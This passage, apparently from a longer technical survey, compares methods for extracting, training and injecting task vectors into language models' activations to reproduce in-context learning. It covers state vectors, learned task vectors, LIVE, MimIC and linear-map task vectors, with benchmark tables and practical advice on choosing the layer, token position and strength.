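a_i − a_(i−1) = (W_i − W_(i−1)) q_i + W_(i−1) (q_i − q_(i−1))

Only the first term resembles a gradient step, though it also includes a change in W_0. The second term appears because the next arrow follows a different word.

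Restoring the softmax changes the picture further. A head's few-shot output u is then the same kind of mixture that Liu and colleagues use to justify in-context vectors. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write it as

u = w u′ + b

where u′ is the output without attention to the demonstrations, w the share of attention left for other tokens, and b the demonstrations' contribution. The linear version amounts to setting w = 1. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the demonstrations, however, w is 0.2, and the query's own contribution shrinks to a fifth. For the same reason, each new demonstration takes attention away from the earlier ones, so its effect is not a separate term that subtraction can isolate.

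Xiong and colleagues build a method on this formula. They average w and b over several queries and apply the averages to a new query's head outputs, so the result still depends on that query. Overwriting with a state vector corresponds to w = 0, which discards the arrow's own attention output. On four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, their method did better overall than last-token, function and in-context vectors, but they did not test state vectors.

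### Replacing momentum with other optimizers

If the changes E_i acted as gradients, one might expect other standard optimizers to work on them. Li and colleagues tried three in Llama 2 7B, again with only the query in the prompt.

| Algorithm applied to the changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Momentum | 65.2% |
| Adagrad | 11.7% |
| Adam | 6.7% |
| RMSprop | 0.8% |

Each algorithm's output is added to the averaged vector, which reaches about 64% alone. The three alternatives therefore made the result worse, probably because of how they scale their steps. All three divide each entry of the gradient by a measure of that entry's recent size. In Adagrad's first step, for example, changes of 2 and 0.02 both become 1 before multiplication by the step size. This is useful in training, where a small gradient may belong to an important weight. In a state vector, it can move thousands of entries that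 barely changed as far as the few that carry the trend.

A small enough step size would have brought all three back to about 64%, so the scores reflect the settings as much as the algorithms. They show that the analogy is a poor guide to which algorithm will work, but they do not refute it, because Li and colleagues did not search the settings exhaustively, and real training can also fail with a bad step size. The success of momentum does not confirm the analogy either, since extrapolating a trend could help even if the trend has nothing to do with gradients.

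Li and colleagues interpret the failures differently in two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they point to a "discrepancy" between state vectors and parameters updated by gradient descent. In the version published at NeurIPS, they blame the optimizers, which need more history than a few demonstrations provide and have more settings to tune. They add that the usual settings from gradient descent worked badly. Both versions concede that the definition of state vectors "lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation". A later paper, *Iterative Vectors*, also refines activations as if they were gradients, without backpropagation. It reports that its method improved in-context performance in four models.

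## Training the vector or the weights that inject it

State vectors follow a fixed formula, but other methods measure how well a vector works and use the result to fit only the strength of an extracted vector, the whole vector, or a map that produces a different vector for each query. These methods don't change the model's weights.

### Training four scalars per layer

Implicit in-context learning fits the fewest numbers, only 128 in a 32-layer model. Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind state vectors, start from the context vector, which holds the mean attention and MLP outputs of each layer, ā_l and m̄_l. For a new query, they change the update in each layer to

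h_l = h_(l−1) + (λ_a ā_l + β_a a_l) + (λ_m m̄_l + β_m m_l)

where a_l and m_l are the outputs that the query itself produces. The change applies at every token of the query. Each layer has its own four scalars. Setting every λ to 0 and every β to 1 would leave the model as it was, and training starts nearby, at λ = 0.1 and β = 1.

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct label over the demonstrations D:

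L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(y | x, v, c)

Here v is the context vector and c is the set of scalars. Training uses no labeled examples beyond the demonstrations that produced v, usually five per class. A hundred passes over them take one or two minutes on a single A100 GPU.

This double use of the demonstrations carries a risk. With ten film reviews, each review supplies a tenth of the vector that is supposed to help classify it, so the scalars could overfit. To make them more robust, Li and colleagues disturb the hidden state during training, once after each attention output and once after each MLP output:

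h ← h + γ‖h‖η

where η is a list of independent random numbers with variance 1. The trained scalars also worked well with context vectors from five new sets of demonstrations, so they need fitting only once per task.

The table gives average accuracy over nine classification tasks in Llama 2 7B, where the few-shot prompt reached 76.4%.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 58.1% |
| Full method | 75.1% |
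| Attention outputs only | 67.0% |
| MLP outputs only | 70.3% |
| Hidden states instead of outputs | 56.8% |
| No noise (γ = 0) | 72.2% |
| Ten times the noise (γ = 0.01) | 40.5% |
| β fixed at 1, λ positive | 63.6% |
| Weights λ and 1 − λ, times a positive scale | 71.4% |
| Random vector instead of the context vector | 34.6% |

Mixing in a stored hidden state at every layer probably fails because each state already contains the outputs of earlier layers. The state after layer 20, for example, includes the outputs of layers 1 to 19, so this method adds the early outputs repeatedly, whereas mixing in attention and MLP outputs adds each one only once.

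The noise level is easy to set too high because η is long. In Llama 2 7B, η has 4,096 entries and a typical length of √4,096 = 64. The noise is therefore about 6% as long as the hidden state at the standard γ of 0.001, and 64% as long at 0.01, which is enough to obscure most of what the state contains.

Li and colleagues conjecture that the unrestricted formula performs better because it allows subtraction. On news topics, the trained scalars do fluctuate from layer to layer, and some are negative. But fixing β at 1 also prevents the method from shrinking the query's own outputs, so the 11.5-point gap doesn't isolate the benefit of subtraction.

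The method also did slightly better than LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that adds small trainable corrections to a model's weight matrices. LoRA averaged 73.2% after training 4.2 million parameters on the same few examples. Prompt tuning, which trains extra input embeddings, reached 54.9%.

Training the scalars helps much less in newer models. Kwon and colleagues ran implicit in-context learning on eight of the nine tasks, first with the starting values λ = 0.1 and β = 1 and then with trained scalars.

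| Model | Query alone | Starting values | Trained scalars | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 62.6% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 60.4% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 66.4% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 62.9% | 68.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Training added 15 to 20 points in the Llama 2 models but only 1 to 6 in the others. On hate speech, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 62% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues developed their settings on Llama 2 7B and two older models, so a different noise level or learning rate might work better for the newer ones.

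Dynamic vector construction, or DyVec, also keeps extracted activations and trains how the model uses them. It divides the outputs of attention heads into segments and trains with REINFORCE, an algorithm for discrete choices, which have no gradient. In its textbook form, REINFORCE samples a choice c, measures a reward R, and takes a gradient step on the loss −R log p(c), so that choices with high rewards become more likely. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested DyVec in *Beyond Demonstrations* on six classification tasks, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B and eight demonstrations. In relative terms, its accuracy was 33% higher than that of function vectors and 169% higher than that of last-token vectors, but only 3.7% higher than that of multimodal task vectors, which average the outputs of many attention heads.

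### Training the whole vector

A learned task vector does not start from demonstrations. Yang and colleagues add a vector θ to the hidden state of a query without demonstrations and minimize

L(θ) = −log p(y | x, θ)

over labeled examples, where y is the correct answer to query x. For answers of several tokens, they average the log-probabilities of the tokens. Gradient descent works backward through the layers above the injection but changes only θ, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B.

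At layer 16 of that model's 32, learned vectors averaged 83.5% over seven tasks: capitals, antonyms, capitalizing a word's first letter, and four kinds of text classification. The last-token vector averaged 37.8% at the same layer, and the function vector 37.3%. A prompt with eight demonstrations averaged just under 80%. The learned vector also scored higher than both extracted vectors at all the other layers.

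Yang and colleagues used far more labeled data to learn the vectors than the eight demonstrations. For each task, they took as many examples from the training set as there were in the test set, from fewer than 100 for capitals to as many as 1,000 for text classification. For antonyms, they used 240 pairs for training and 160 to decide when to stop. Training ran for at most ten rounds, each using no more than 100 examples. These datasets are small for fine-tuning, but someone with only eight labeled examples could not reproduce the result.

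Yang and colleagues also compared a learned vector with two fine-tuning methods on film reviews, restricting all three to the first layer and to a similar number of trained values.

| Method | Values trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning (trained keys and values that attention treats as extra tokens) | 4,096 | 85.7% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 91.6% |
| Learned task vector | 4,096 | 92.9% |

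The 1.3-point lead over LoRA means little, because chance alone could produce a gap of about that size on a test set of at most 1,000 reviews. People also normally apply LoRA to many layers, so the comparison shows only that a single vector works well with very few trainable parameters.

Learned vectors can also produce answers longer than one word. Yang and colleagues trained one on questions that offer a choice between an immediate reward and a larger one later, with the short-sighted choice as the target. A language model rated the resulting written answers as more short-sighted than answers given after eight demonstrations. In at least one case, adding two vectors combined their tasks. The sum of a vector for English-to-French translation and one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones was better than demonstrations at turning "actor" into "actrice".

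### How later layers act on a learned vector

Each layer contains nonlinear steps, so the effect of an added vector could in principle be complicated. Yang and colleagues found it to be close to linear on film reviews. Let H be the final hidden state for a review without injection, and H′ the state after adding θ at some earlier layer. They looked for a matrix W such that

H′ − H ≈ Wθ

A single θ cannot determine the whole matrix W, so the method adds random noise to θ many times and fits W to all the resulting changes.

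To test W, they used it to build a new vector from scratch. They summed the unembedding rows for "positive" and "negative", which gives the direction that raises both words' scores at the end of the network, and multiplied the sum by W to carry it back to the injection layer. They then rescaled the result to the length of θ and injected it. At most layers, it was about as accurate as the trained vector.

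This is good evidence for linearity, but it also shows that the vector has little to do on this task. The rebuilt vector favors "positive" and "negative" equally and contains no information about which reviews deserve which label. The model must already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and need the vector only to express the difference in the right words. In Horiba and colleagues' terms, the vector supplies task recognition and hardly any of the mapping.

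An exactly linear effect cannot explain the antonym task, because it would shift the final state by the same Wθ for every query, raising the score of "cold" as much after "big" as after "hot". The vector could then suppress irrelevant words, but not trigger a lookup that depends on the query. Yang and colleagues fitted W only on film reviews, so the near-linearity may not extend to lookup tasks.

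They also split W into a rotation and a stretch, in either order, which is possible for any square matrix. Vectors injected early undergo a large rotation. An early vector decoded directly through the unembedding matrix gives words unrelated to the task, but after the rotation it gives related ones. Vectors injected late already point toward task-related words, and the remaining layers mostly change their length.

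Much of the injected vector's effect passes through attention heads. When a head attends to the token that received θ, its output changes by c·W_O W_V θ, where W_V and W_O are the head's fixed value and output matrices and c is the attention weight. This change is linear in θ if c stays the same. Yang and colleagues summed W_O W_V θ over all the later heads and injected the total in place of θ, which restored much of the accuracy gain in Llama 3.1 8B. This reconstruction failed in three of the eight models they tried, but in all eight, disabling the 10% of heads that mattered most to the vector's effect did far more damage than disabling a random 10%.

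### Trained vectors for questions about images

Answering questions about pictures is hard for extracted vectors because one dataset mixes several skills. "What is this?" requires naming an object, "How many are there?" requires counting, and other questions need only a yes or no. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that a last-token vector often made the 9-billion-parameter model IDEFICS answer "yes" or "no" to questions that called for neither.

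LIVE instead trains a vector v_l and a strength α_l for each layer, adding α_l v_l to the hidden state of every token. Its loss has two parts:

L = KL(P_few-shot ‖ P_vector) + λ · (−log P_vector(correct answer))

The first part of Peng and colleagues' loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions after 32 demonstrations and its predictions with the vectors. They draw new demonstrations at random for each training question, so the vectors should pick up what different sets of demonstrations have in common. The second part is the same label loss that Yang and colleagues use.

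After training on 8,000 questions, LIVE reached 58.5% on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, compared with 56.2% for a prompt with 32 demonstrations and 43.7% for the last-token vector. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, LIVE reached 50.1%, compared with 48.5% for the 32-demonstration prompt and 32.7% for the last-token vector. LIVE needed about a twenty-fifth of the computation of the 32-demonstration prompt.

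Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, followed the mathematics of attention more closely. As Liu and colleagues' formula for in-context vectors shows, demonstrations shift a head's output by an amount that depends on how much attention the query's tokens give them. LIVE adds the same shift for every query, and does so after the MLP. Jiang and colleagues' method, MimIC, gives each attention head its own trained vector v and a strength μ that varies with the query:

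output = A_query + μ(q) · v, where μ(q) = e^f(q) / (e^f(q) + Z)

Here A_query is the head's output without demonstrations, q is the current token's attention query vector, and Z is the sum of that token's exponentiated attention scores over the tokens of the task query. The trained linear function f estimates the logarithm of the same sum over the tokens of the missing demonstrations.

The loss uses the squared distance between the model's hidden states with the trained vectors and its hidden states after demonstrations, instead of the divergence between predictions. Jiang and colleagues sum this distance over the query's tokens, average it over layers, and add half the label loss. The table compares the methods in IDEFICS, with both sets of vectors trained on 1,000 examples.

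| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2% | 48.5% |
| LIVE | 53.7% | 46.1% |
| MimIC, same strength for all queries | 58.0% | 50.9% |
| MimIC | 59.6% | 52.1% |

With an eighth of its original training data, LIVE scored lower than the demonstrations, while MimIC still scored higher. Varying the strength with the query accounts for only 1 to 2 points of the difference between the two methods, so most of it must come from MimIC's other changes, such as placing vectors in individual heads and matching hidden states. In the newer Idefics2, MimIC scored 69.3% on VQAv2 and 58.7% on OK-VQA, against 66.2% and 57.7% for eight demonstrations. These scores may be slightly high, since Jiang and colleagues report results from the best round of training.

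### Fitting a map instead of a vector

MimIC changes the length of its vectors from query to query but not their direction. The linear-map task vector of Kwon and colleagues, from May 2026, can change in both respects. They choose N queries without labels and run the model on each one twice, with and without the same demonstrations. The columns of a matrix H hold the final-layer states of the last token without demonstrations, and the columns of Y hold the shifts that the demonstrations cause. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimizes

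‖Y − WH‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps W from growing large to fit noise. The solution requires no gradient descent:

W = Y Hᵀ (H Hᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. For a new query with zero-shot state h, the task vector is v = Wh, and the model predicts its answer from h + v.

Suppose a favorable review has the zero-shot state (1, 1) and an unfavorable one has (1, −1). Demonstrations make the model more decisive, shifting the first state by (0, 3) and the second by (0, −3).

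| Method | Shift for the favorable review | Shift for the unfavorable review |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | (0, 3) | (0, −3) |
| Mean difference | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Linear map, λ = 0 | (0, 3) | (0, −3) |
| Linear map, λ = 1 | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |

The two shifts average to zero, so the best constant vector is zero. The linear map triples the second entry of the state, which works for both reviews. A penalty of λ = 1 shrinks the map's shift by a third.

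In Llama 3.1 8B, W has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, but far fewer degrees of freedom. An equivalent form of the solution is

v = Y (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀ h

which is a weighted sum of the N shifts in Y. The new query's state determines the weights. Every linear-map task vector is thus a blend of shifts that real demonstrations caused, whereas gradient descent on labels can move a vector anywhere.

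Kwon and colleagues used up to 30 labeled demonstrations and N = 256. Reducing N to 128 lowered accuracy by half a point, and reducing it to 64 lowered accuracy by three points. Fitting the map took 43 seconds per task in Llama 3.1 8B.

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 9.2% over existing methods, but that is the margin in only one model, Llama 2 13B, where the linear map averaged 79.5% on the eight datasets and the averaged state vector 70.2%. In the other four models, the linear map scored 2.9 to 7.9 points higher than the best competing method, and the mean margin over all five models is 5.7 points. This comparison includes implicit in-context learning only with its scalars at their starting values. With trained scalars, that method scored higher than the linear map in both Llama 2 models and lower in the three newer ones.

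To test whether the vector has to depend on the query, Kwon and colleagues replaced the map with a constant in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 55.7%, below the 63.5% with no vector. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of constant vectors, because they placed the constant at the final layer, where no later layers can use it. A last-token vector at a well-chosen earlier layer reached 70.8% in this model, even though it is also the same for every query. More flexible maps did better than the linear one, with 77.7% for a two-layer network and 79.4% for a 16-layer network, but they need gradient descent, and the 16-layer network took over five times as long to fit.

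The method is much weaker when the answer is long. Applying it only before the first word of the output raised the translation score from 28.4 to 30.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while demonstrations gave 35.7. It slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fitting and applying the map at every word raised GSM8K accuracy from 22% to 29%, still far below the 50% with demonstrations.

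Task operators, which Xiong and colleagues published in October 2026, also replace the constant vector with a map, u = wu′ + b. This map acts on every head in every layer, but it is far more restricted than a full matrix because it can rescale a head's output u′ but not mix its entries. Implicit in-context learning has the same form, with β as w and λā as b, but it trains one pair of scalars per layer, shared by all the heads in that layer. Xiong and colleagues instead calculate w and b directly from the attention weights.

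Both the scaling and the added vector can be essential to the operator. When Xiong and colleagues applied the operator in Qwen3 4B only at the fixed words of the prompt template, translation accuracy was 67%. With either part alone, it was zero, even after that part was refitted to work by itself. On GSM8K, scaling alone matched the full operator at 80%, while the added vector alone gave 35%, less than half the accuracy with no intervention. A query-dependent method doesn't necessarily need gradient descent either. Adaptive Task Vectors, which trains a small language model to write a vector for each query, reached 48% on the same translation task with 128 labeled examples, while the operators needed eight examples. With 128 examples, however, the trained method did better at removing duplicates from a list, scoring 27% to the operators' 17%.

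### Whether a trained vector still represents the demonstrations

Hendel and colleagues defined θ(S) as a vector the model computes from the demonstrations S. A learned task vector does not depend on S, because it is trained without demonstrations. It may therefore show what a vector can make the model do, but nothing about what the model infers from a prompt. How far this objection applies to a method depends on its training target.

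| Method | Numbers fitted | Target | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit in-context learning | 128 | Correct labels | The demonstrations, usually five per class |
| Learned task vector | 4,096 | Correct answers | 400 labeled pairs for antonyms |
| LIVE | 131,104 | Few-shot predictions and correct answers | 8,000 labeled questions |
| MimIC | About 260,000 | Few-shot hidden states and correct answers | 1,000 labeled examples |
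| Linear-map task vector | 16.8 million | Few-shot hidden states | Up to 30 demonstrations and 256 unlabeled queries |

The objection is strongest against learned task vectors, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Yang and colleagues' own transfer test. They trained a vector on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and injected it on six other tasks. Accuracy was between 0% and 1.3% on five of them and 46% on the sixth, RTE, a similar task with the same labels, "true" and "false". Guessing between the two labels would do about as well, so the vector apparently transferred the label words and little or none of the skill. The vectors for SNLI and RTE were also closer in direction than those for other pairs of tasks.

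Yang and colleagues report that these vectors move hidden states toward the path they follow when the prompt includes demonstrations. At each layer, they tracked how often the hidden state would already give the right answer, how strongly it favored the right label over the wrong one, and how closely it aligned with the label words. But all three measures concern the labels, so almost any vector that improved the answers would improve these measures too.

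LIVE offers better evidence because Peng and colleagues trained it with each part of the loss separately.

| Training target | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 41.6% | 44.0% |
| Few-shot predictions only | 54.8% | 46.9% |
| Both | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| 32 demonstrations, no vector | 56.2% | 48.5% |

Vectors trained only to imitate the few-shot predictions score within two points of few-shot prompting but do not exceed it. Adding the labels to training raises the score by three to four points and puts LIVE ahead, so that lead cannot be attributed to information the model inferred from its prompt. Training on labels alone worked much worse here than in Yang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a single correct answer gives little information about how to handle an open-ended mixture of questions, whereas the few-shot predictions give a probability for every word.

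Peng and colleagues also compared the direction in which each method moves the hidden state of the first answer token with the direction in which 32 demonstrations move it. The cosine similarity for LIVE was 0.74 on VQAv2 and 0.83 on OK-VQA. For the last-token vector it was 0.49 and 0.33, and for the function vector and in-context vector it was close to zero or negative in most cases. By this measure, the trained vector approximates the effect of demonstrations better than the extracted vectors do. A vector extracted from a real prompt may therefore not reproduce that prompt's effect faithfully, while a trained vector can if the few-shot prompt is part of the training target.

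Even then the match is loose. Jiang and colleagues found that the average distance from the 32-shot states on VQAv2 was 43.0 with no vector, 33.8 with LIVE and 30.2 with MimIC. MimIC removes only 30% of the distance but answers more questions correctly than the prompt it imitates. Some of the remaining distance may come from the particular demonstrations in each prompt, which a general vector should not reproduce.

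Implicit in-context learning extracts a context vector from demonstrations and trains 128 scalars to inject it. Accuracy hardly changed when Li and colleagues gave the demonstrations random labels before extracting the vector, but the method stopped working when they used random labels to train the scalars. So the correct pairing of inputs and labels matters mainly in training, even though the scalars are few. The scalars also depend on the context vector, since the method failed when a random vector replaced it.

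The linear map is the most direct answer to the objection, because it is fitted without the labels of its 256 queries and its only target is the shift that demonstrations cause. But the demonstrations can be given to a different model. Kwon and colleagues fitted a map from the zero-shot states of Qwen 2.5 7B to the word scores that the 72-billion-parameter version gave after ten or so demonstrations. This borrowed map reproduced what the larger model had inferred, including its mistakes. It raised the smaller model's average accuracy to 80.0%, from 73.6% with its own map, but accuracy fell by 13 points on question types, where the larger model gained less from demonstrations than the smaller one did.

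A vector trained on labels is still useful for studying the model, as a ceiling against which to compare extracted vectors. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vector was more than twice as accurate as the last-token vector, although both had the same number of entries and were used at the same token. The later layers could evidently use a single vector there well, so the extracted vector must have failed because of its contents.

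## Choosing the layer, token position and strength

Layer 16, halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, was convenient for that comparison, but it isn't the best layer for every kind of vector. Injecting a task vector requires choosing a layer and one or more token positions, and methods that add the vector also require choosing a strength. These choices can matter as much as the extraction method.

### How to run a layer sweep

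The usual way to choose a layer is to try them all:

1. Divide the labeled examples into demonstrations for extracting the vector, a development set and a test set.
2. Extract a vector at each candidate layer, inject it there, and measure accuracy on the development set.
3. Fix the layer with the highest accuracy.
4. Run that one setting on the test set and report the result.

If the method adds its vector, the sweep should cover strength as well, because the best strength can differ from layer to layer.

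Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test set makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a vector's true accuracy is 60% at every one. On 100 test queries, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the results were independent, the highest of the 32 would average about 70%. Trying more settings increases this inflation. With ten strengths at each layer, the highest of the 320 results would average about 74%. In practice, neighboring layers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

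A small development set causes a milder problem, since the sweep may pick a poor layer but the test result is still unbiased. In their work on implicit in-context learning, Li and colleagues chose the layer for last-token vectors on 32 extra examples per task. At 60% accuracy, a result on 32 examples has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so this sweep could easily pick a layer that is a few points less accurate than the best one. For in-context vectors, they searched for the best strength by hand and reported the best performance, without describing a separate development set. This probably inflates the in-context vector's results slightly. For the state-vector experiments, Li and colleagues set aside 30% of the examples left after extraction and chose a layer for each task. This gave them over 700 development examples for antonyms, but only about 58 for plurals.

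### Which layers work best

| Method | Models | Layer evidence | What changes in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token vector | LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B | Peak at a similar intermediate layer in all three | Where the vector is read and where it is injected |
| State vector | Llama 2 7B | Rises to about layer 14 of 32, then falls | How many layers are read and overwritten |
| Function vector | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 70B | Fixed at layers 9 of 28, 15 of 44 and 26 of 80; collapses in late layers | Only where the vector is injected |
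| Context vector | Llama 2 7B | Best at all layers together | Which layers receive the vector |
| Learned task vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Best in early layers, with a gradual decline | The vector itself, trained again for each layer |

The first and third rows suggest different rules of thumb for choosing the layer. Hendel and colleagues found the peak at a similar layer number in three LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers. Todd and colleagues chose a fixed fraction of the depth, about one third. The two rules diverge in large models, since layer 14 is 44% of the way through a 32-layer model but only 23% of the way through a 60-layer one. Either rule gives a reasonable starting point for a sweep over layers, but the sweep is still necessary.

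Li and colleagues tried injecting context vectors into one third of the layers at a time. The early third gave 58.2% average accuracy, about the same as the 58.1% for the query alone. The middle third gave 64.1%, the late third 64.0%, and all layers together 75.1%. Using all layers gains 17 points, while the gains from the three thirds add up to only 12, so the layers seem to complement one another. Using all layers also involves three times as many trained scalars as using one third, which may account for some of the difference.

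Learned task vectors match or beat the few-shot prompt in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Their accuracy declines with depth, but they still have a substantial effect in late layers, where their lead over last-token and function vectors is especially large. Yang and colleagues saw the same advantage in two Llama 2 models and two other Llama 3 models.

### Why extracted vectors fail in early and late layers

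A task vector can fail at a given layer because it contains the wrong information or because the model cannot use a vector injected there. A sweep of last-token vectors cannot distinguish these causes, because it changes the extraction and injection layers together. Function vectors and learned task vectors help separate the two causes.

A task vector copied from an early layer works poorly, probably because the arrow token's state has not yet gathered much information about the demonstrations. The model can use a vector injected in early layers, since learned task vectors, which don't come from that state, do best there.

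Li and colleagues suggest that in late layers, after layer 14, the state vector picks up noise from the answer the model is computing for the dummy query. Yang and colleagues' measurements on film reviews support this. With demonstrations in the prompt, the last token's state in Llama 3.1 8B begins to align with the label words between layers 18 and 20, so a vector read after those layers may carry the dummy query's label.

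But this cannot be the whole explanation, because function vectors also become much less effective when injected in late layers. Averaging over many queries should remove any one query's answer from them, and their contents do not change with the injection layer. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers nonlinear computations in later layers, which cannot happen if it is injected too late. In all eight models that Yang and colleagues examined, the attention heads that matter most to a learned vector's effect are also concentrated in the layers just after the injection.

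Yang and colleagues argue that the success of learned vectors at late layers challenges the idea of a critical depth beyond which the model cannot use an injected vector. They are right that there is no strict cutoff, but the vectors trained for late layers work more directly. When the injection comes before about layer 18, the state takes several more layers to move toward the label words. After about layer 20, it moves immediately because the vector already points toward them.

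Directly raising the probability of the label words can be enough for classification, which accounts for four of the seven tasks. It is not enough for antonyms, because a constant shift of the final state favors the same words after every query. The late-layer results are therefore compatible with lookup tasks needing several layers after the injection. The seven-task average accuracy does not show how much of the late-layer success comes from classification.

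### Which tokens should receive the vector

The last token is the standard choice because the model predicts the answer from its final state. A vector at any earlier token can affect the answer only if attention heads in later layers carry its effect forward. Yang and colleagues compared several choices in Llama 3.1 8B, with these average accuracies over the seven tasks:

| Where the vector is injected | Last-token vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
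|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

For the extracted methods, the test in the second row changes both where Yang and colleagues inject the vector and where they read the activations, so it doesn't establish that extracted vectors work only at the last token. If they counted the fourth token from the start of the few-shot prompt, it falls within or just after the first demonstration, before the model has processed the others, and the resulting vector could hardly represent the task. A cleaner test would read the vector at the last token and inject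 it at the fourth.

The learned vector, in contrast, was trained specifically for the fourth token. Its 78.4% shows that later layers can use a suitable vector placed there, but it doesn't show that a vector trained for the last token would work at the fourth. For the word tasks, the fourth token may also be at or near the end of the prompt, since a query such as "France Answer:" is only a few tokens long.

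The results in the other rows also depend on how each method injects its vector. Overwriting the last five tokens can erase the query. In "France Answer:", the five-token window covers the whole prompt, so later layers receive the dummy query's states instead of those for "France". Function vectors and learned vectors are added to the existing states, which preserves the query, and they degrade less or even improve.

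Overwriting the last token at every fourth layer discards the effect of each previous overwrite, so only the final one, near the end of the network, matters. The 19.2% is therefore a late-layer result, and it is about half of what the same method achieves at layer 16.

Adding has the opposite problem, because the copies accumulate. Yang and colleagues added the same function vector at each chosen layer. Eight copies in a 32-layer model add up to eight times the vector in the running sum, apart from any changes the layers in between make. The fall from 37.3% to 6.1% may therefore come from excessive strength, and dividing each copy by eight would have been a fairer test.

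Learned vectors avoid this because each layer and token receives its own vector, and training adjusts them together. Using five tokens instead of one raised accuracy by three points. However, accuracy fell to 51.4% with five tokens at eight layers, which means training 40 vectors, or 163,840 numbers. The losses were mainly on capitals, capitalization and antonyms, and Yang and colleagues attribute them to overfitting. Capitals had fewer than 100 labeled examples for training and validation combined. Injecting at every second or every eighth layer gave similar results to injecting at every fourth.

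The context vector benefits much more from injection at all tokens. Li and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 59.9% when injecting it at a random token, 62.1% at the first, 66.8% at the last and 75.1% at all tokens. The last token is again the best single choice, but it provides only about half of the gain over the query alone that injecting at all tokens does. Injecting at all tokens adds no parameters, because the method trains four scalars per layer either way.

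When an answer has several words, each generated token becomes the new last token, so the experimenter must also choose whether to add the vector again at each step. In their tests on ordinary sentences, Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the last token of the prompt and again at each later prediction.

### How to set the strength

A method that overwrites the hidden state has no strength to set. When a method adds the task vector v, scaled by a strength α, to a hidden state h, the effect depends on the length of αv relative to the length of h. Hidden states differ in length between layers, so the same α can have a strong effect at one layer and a weak effect at another. For example, if v has length 20 and α = 1, the added vector is half as long as a hidden state of length 40, but a tenth as long as a hidden state of length 200 at a later layer. Restoring the original ratio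 at the later layer would require α = 5.

When Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce a learned vector's effect through the attention heads, adding each layer's share of the effect separately worked less well than adding the total at one layer. They attribute this to the differences in scale, which make it hard to find a suitable size for each share and risk pushing the states outside their normal range.

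There are four common ways to choose the strength:

- **Use the natural length.** Todd and colleagues add the function vector as it is, which amounts to α = 1.
- **Search.** For in-context vectors, Li and colleagues tried 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, followed by a finer search between 0.01 and 0.1.
- **Match a reference length.** Horiba and colleagues rescale their reweighted vector to the length of the hidden state it joins.
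- **Train it.** A learned task vector acquires its length and direction together, and implicit in-context learning trains separate strengths for each layer.

The best strengths from this search ranged from 0.0001 for news topics to 0.02 for most other tasks, a 200-fold difference within one model, even though all nine tasks are classification. A strength that works for one task may therefore fail on another. Strengths from different papers are not comparable either, because the vectors have different lengths. Im and Li, for example, used multipliers from 0.5 to 3.

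If the strength is too low, the model continues "big →" much as it would without a vector, and accuracy stays close to that of the query alone. The in-context vector for news topics came close to this at a strength of 0.0001.

If the strength is too large, the outputs become alike because the added vector outweighs the differences between queries. Suppose two queries have states of length 1 at right angles to each other, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the same vector of length 10, at right angles to both, raises their similarity to 100/101, or 0.99. The model may then choose the same label for every review or name the same city for every country. In longer answers, it may repeat itself, as Brumley and colleagues saw with in-context vectors.

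Accuracy can be low because α is too low or too high, so it helps to read some of the outputs before changing it. α is probably too low if the outputs match those produced without the vector, and too high if they are nearly the same for every query. A wrong vector or layer can also cause either symptom, in which case changing α will not help much.

The right strength also depends on what the prompt already contains. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B was just under 80%, and adding the function vector lowered it to 74.8%. The last token already had the task information from the demonstrations, so adding the vector may have made the task signal too strong. The learned vector raised accuracy to 84.6%, but Yang and colleagues had trained it on prompts with demonstrations for this test.

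### Where task vectors form in small trained transformers

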